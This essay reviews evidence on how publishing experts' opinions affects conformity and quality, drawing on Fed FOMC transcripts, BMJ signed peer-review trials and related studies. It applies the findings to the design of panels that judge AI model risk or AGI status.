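The advisers are right about 50 of the 80 paintings, or 62.5%. Good advisers give 30 of the 50 correct opinions but only 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so if investors learn only whether an adviser was right, being right improves the adviser's reputation. Advisers therefore have a reason to report honestly what the evidence suggests, since that gives them the best chance of being right.

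If investors can also read each opinion, an adviser who calls a forgery genuine is exposed as a guesser, because good advisers never miss a forgery. But calling a genuine painting a forgery doesn't harm an adviser's reputation, since good advisers do this as often as guessers. The safe answer is therefore always "forgery", even when the evidence suggests the painting is genuine. If every adviser gives that answer, they are right about only 40 paintings, and investors can no longer tell who is good.

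This happens only when one answer is much more flattering than the other. If the good advisers also judged at least three-quarters of the genuine paintings correctly, advisers would still give honest advice when their opinions were published, and investors would benefit from reading them. A panel that decides whether AI models are dangerous might have the same problem if missing a danger would end a member's career but raising a false alarm would not.

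Prat also found that experts have more reason to conform when outsiders can see an opinion but not yet its results, because only the fear of being proved wrong keeps them from conforming. This is an argument for publishing opinions after a delay.

Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, showed that revealing the consequences can also do harm if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. If delaying a safe model does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 2 units from release and 0.9 from delay. But an expert who mainly wants to be proved right will call the model safe, because that judgement will be right nine times out of ten.

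### The transcripts that the Federal Reserve kept

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It has seven governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Only 12 of the 19 can vote at any one time, but all take part in the discussion. Since the 1970s the staff had recorded meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them but kept typed transcripts.

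Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that if members had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

This gave researchers a natural experiment. Until that autumn, members thought their words would stay private, and afterwards the same people expected them to become public in five years. The change came from outside pressure and surprised most members, so it was not a response to how they had been debating.

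The committee's formal votes had always been public, but they did not show most of the disagreement. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examined 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 and found that 22% of members' recommendations during discussions differed from the final decision, compared with only 7% of formal votes. Meade (2005) pointed out a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conferences and 9% in official decisions. The public votes on credit defaults and new drugs could also understate disagreement, although the FDA reduces the pressure to conform by having its advisers vote simultaneously.

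Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 to study what members said before they voted. They found that members voiced less dissent from Greenspan's proposals once they knew the transcripts would be published. Meade and Stasavage's 2004 working paper also reported less dissent in members' opinions on the current interest rate and on the likely direction of future changes.

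Under secrecy, governors had disagreed with the chair in 29% of their recommendations. Over their longer period, Iaryczower and colleagues estimated that publicity was associated with a drop in this rate of about ten percentage points. For the regional presidents, the drop in disagreement was two to four points.

Greenspan's warning therefore seems partly right. But comparing the years before and after 1993 can't isolate the effect of publicity, because the economy also changed and President Clinton appointed more academic economists as governors. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) links the committee's united front to the unusual power of its chair, so members may also have deferred to Greenspan more as his reputation grew.

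### Junior and senior members

Hansen and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing junior members with senior ones. Publicity should affect junior members more, because outsiders know less about their ability, whereas a recession gives every member something new to discuss.

They used a computer model to sort the language of 149 meetings into 40 topics, based on which words tend to occur together, and then measured how much each member talked about each topic. They also counted words, statements, questions and numbers. Their main comparison covers the four years before and four years after the change, and includes only the 19 members who were serving when it happened.

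The researchers treated two parts of each meeting separately. Members began by describing the state of the economy and later discussed what to do about interest rates. The table's last column compares a junior member with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed. All changes are percentages of the average before November 1993.

| Measure | Change for all members | Extra change for a junior member |
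| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers mentioned, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers mentioned, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Words, policy discussion | +30% | No clear difference |
| Statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting, policy discussion | No clear change | +3.5% |

The average member made about one fewer statement in each policy discussion, down from 6.3, but spoke for longer in total. Hansen and colleagues took this as a sign that members were reading more from prepared scripts and debating less.

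After 1993, the junior members became more disciplined in the economic discussion and more conformist in the policy discussion. They had weeks to prepare for the economic discussion, in which Greenspan said little, and they brought more data to it and raised topics that their colleagues were not covering. Greenspan opened the policy discussion with his own proposal, so the others had to react on the spot. There the junior members asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and were slightly less likely to disagree. A new member could thus impress future readers with good employment figures, then avoid embarrassment by supporting the chairman's quarter-point rise.

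To find out which effect mattered more, the researchers measured members' influence by whether colleagues later talked about the same topics, giving more weight to colleagues who were influential themselves. After 1993, junior members gained influence on the next meeting's policy discussion relative to senior ones. The gain was about 1% to 12%, depending on the measure and on whether it concerned the whole committee or only Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity, but they did not claim that interest-rate decisions had improved.

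That is a reasonable reading, but influence is an indirect measure of quality, since a committee can spend a whole meeting on a bad idea. Some of the individual results are also fragile. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and if the editors removed short interruptions, this would exaggerate the fall in statements for the average member. (It should matter less for the comparison between junior and senior members, unless the editors treated them differently.)

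The researchers also checked their method by pretending the change had happened in October 1990. Junior members' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion then appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost as much as in the real comparison. That estimate was so imprecise that it could easily be chance, and most other results disappeared, as they should. The evidence on dissent is weaker still. When the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's records of who had voiced dissent, they found no statistically significant difference between junior and senior members.

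Private conversations before meetings don't seem to explain the results. Members of a committee that has to publish transcripts can settle their differences beforehand, and Greenspan did visit governors in their offices the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left out the other governors and studied mainly the regional presidents, who were less likely to have these conversations.

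### Whether less dissent meant worse advice

The fall in dissent would be welcome if members had previously disagreed because of their own biases. The regional presidents usually wanted higher interest rates than the governors. According to Iaryczower and colleagues, publicity narrowed this gap because members who wanted to look competent and impartial pushed their usual preferences less.

Iaryczower and colleagues also estimated how often members recommended the right policy. Publicity improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms. Overall it helped, if mistakes in booms and recessions are equally harmful. This conclusion depends heavily on a statistical model of what each member knew and wanted, because nobody can directly observe which recommendation was right. Still, it is more relevant than a count of dissents, in which every disagreement is taken to be valuable.

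Publicity had a less attractive effect on the regional presidents, who began to respond more to unemployment in their own districts. With publicity, the typical president would recommend an interest rate 0.14 percentage points above the chair's when district unemployment was about three points below the national rate, and 0.14 points below the chair's when it was about three points above. Under secrecy there was no clear relationship. The presidents may have wanted to be seen at home defending local interests, and judging by the model, large regional differences led to more mistakes under publicity. A member of an international AI panel might similarly try to please a government or employer at home.

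*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, a laboratory study by Fehrler and Hughes, found more negative effects. When outsiders could watch, committee members conformed more and the committees made worse use of what their members knew. An experiment can isolate the effect of publicity better than the Fed's history can. But the participants did not have weeks to prepare for a meeting, so the study could not capture the main benefit that Hansen and colleagues found.

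The Bank of England has tried to keep its policymakers well prepared without encouraging them to conform. Its interest-rate committee came to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues approved, because members do their thinking before the second day and have little reason to conform while reading from a script. In Hays's interview *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Ellen Meade expected Kevin Warsh, who had reviewed the bank's practices in 2014, to seek freer debate at the Fed as well.

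### Signed reviews at the BMJ

The BMJ, a medical journal, tested whether reviewers do a worse job if they have to sign their reviews. Journals ask outside scientists to review papers before publication, and traditionally the authors don't learn who the reviewers are. A reviewer who has to sign may take more care, but may also hesitate to criticise someone who could later assess the reviewer's own work.

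In a trial published in 1999, van Rooyen and colleagues sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers, one of whom, chosen at random, had to agree to be named to the authors. On a scale from 1 to 5, the signed reviews scored 3.09 for quality and the anonymous ones 3.06. ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes open publishing in the life sciences, reports that signing had no important effect on how long reviewers took or whether they recommended publication, but made people more likely to refuse to review. It gives the refusal rates as 35% among those asked to sign and 23% among the others.

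In a later trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) randomly divided papers into two groups. In one, the reviewer's signed report would appear on the BMJ's website if the journal published the paper. In the other, only the authors would see the signed report. Because reviewers signed in both groups, the trial measured the effect of making a signed review public rather than the effect of signing.

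The quality scores were again almost identical, differing by 0.04 points in the editors' ratings. Reviewers who expected publication spent about 25 minutes longer. Hansen and colleagues found a similar discipline at the Fed, but the extra effort at the BMJ produced no measurable improvement.

More than half of the people the BMJ approached declined to take part, but it is hard to tell how many did so because of publicity. As ASAPbio explains, the journal asked for their consent before telling them which group their paper was in, so publication could not have caused a difference in refusals between the groups. Some people probably declined because their review might go online, while others may have been busy or have disliked being in an experiment. The people most worried about publicity had probably dropped out before the trial began, so the quality result applies to reviewers who were willing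 to risk having their reviews published.

The BMJ decided that the ethical case for openness outweighed these costs, according to *Open peer review* (2011), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors. An author whose career may suffer from a review has a claim to know who wrote it, whether or not signing improves the review.

### Newer evidence on open review

Later research has mostly supported the finding that signing reviews doesn't reduce their quality. The 2016 review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covered seven randomised trials of open review. On average, reviewers who expected others to learn their names wrote slightly better reports and recommended rejection less often.

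The fall in rejections is as ambiguous as the fall in dissent at the Fed. Anonymous reviewers may have been too harsh, or named reviewers may have been afraid of making enemies. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many of the papers deserved rejection.

*The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 survey of research, describes two trials in which naming reviewers made no difference to review quality and three studies in which named reviews were better on some measure. In a randomised trial at a psychiatry journal, signed reviews scored significantly higher. At the publisher MDPI, where signing is optional, signed reviews were 15% longer on average. But reviewers who choose to sign may be the ones who worked hardest, and a longer review isn't necessarily more useful.

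*Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) compared two similar biology and medical journals, one with open review and one where authors didn't know the reviewers' names. Reports at the open journal were slightly better, but the journals covered different subjects, so their reviewers may have differed in other ways. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but their participants know they are in an experiment, and those who consent may not be typical, as *The present and future of peer review* points out.

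A journal can also publish a review without the reviewer's name. The publisher Elsevier tried this at five journals and let reviewers decide whether to sign. They remained about as willing to review as before, but only about 8% chose to sign. This wasn't a randomised trial, but it suggests that reviewers mind publishing their reasons much less than having their names attached. Meta's Oversight Board similarly publishes dissents without naming the dissenters.

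### From central bankers and reviewers to AI panels

These studies are about publishing discussions and attaching names to opinions, so they offer little support for keeping a body's membership secret. The Fed's members were public figures both before and after 1993, and the only change was whether outsiders would eventually read what each member had said. The BMJ trials likewise changed who could connect a reviewer with a particular review. Many journals thank all their reviewers by name once a year without revealing who reviewed which paper. That practice is closer to publishing a membership list, and the trials didn't test it.

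The studies also didn't test the effect of publishing a body's criteria. Reviewers may worry about offending an author, but they have no similar reason to worry about a journal publishing its instructions to them. This research therefore doesn't justify OpenAI and Microsoft keeping their definition of AGI secret, or the US government withholding the framework for covered models.

The results are more relevant to an AI panel that is deciding whether to publish each member's opinion. A researcher who may want a job at a frontier developer is in a similar position to a reviewer whose future depends on the author. The BMJ's experience suggests that the researcher might still write a good assessment if named, but would be more likely to refuse the invitation. At the refusal rates in the 1999 trial, a body would need about 13 invitations to fill ten anonymous places and about 15 to fill ten named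 ones. The difference matters little if hundreds of people are qualified, but it is a serious problem if only 14 are. The people who refuse may also be those with the most to lose, such as junior researchers without permanent jobs.

Someone who decides whether a company has reached AGI could affect billions of dollars in payments and may face far more pressure to please one side than a BMJ reviewer does. The reviewer gives an opinion on one paper, usually without pay, and can easily decline. Neither the Fed studies nor the trials measured threats or harassment, which were the best reason for withholding health advisers' names.

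All the transcripts in the natural experiment had the same five-year delay, so the studies also can't show whether a one-year delay would make conformity worse or a 20-year delay would eliminate it. In AI, most technical details would be obsolete after five years, but a panel member who had criticised a developer might still be working in the field, and might even be applying to that developer for a job.
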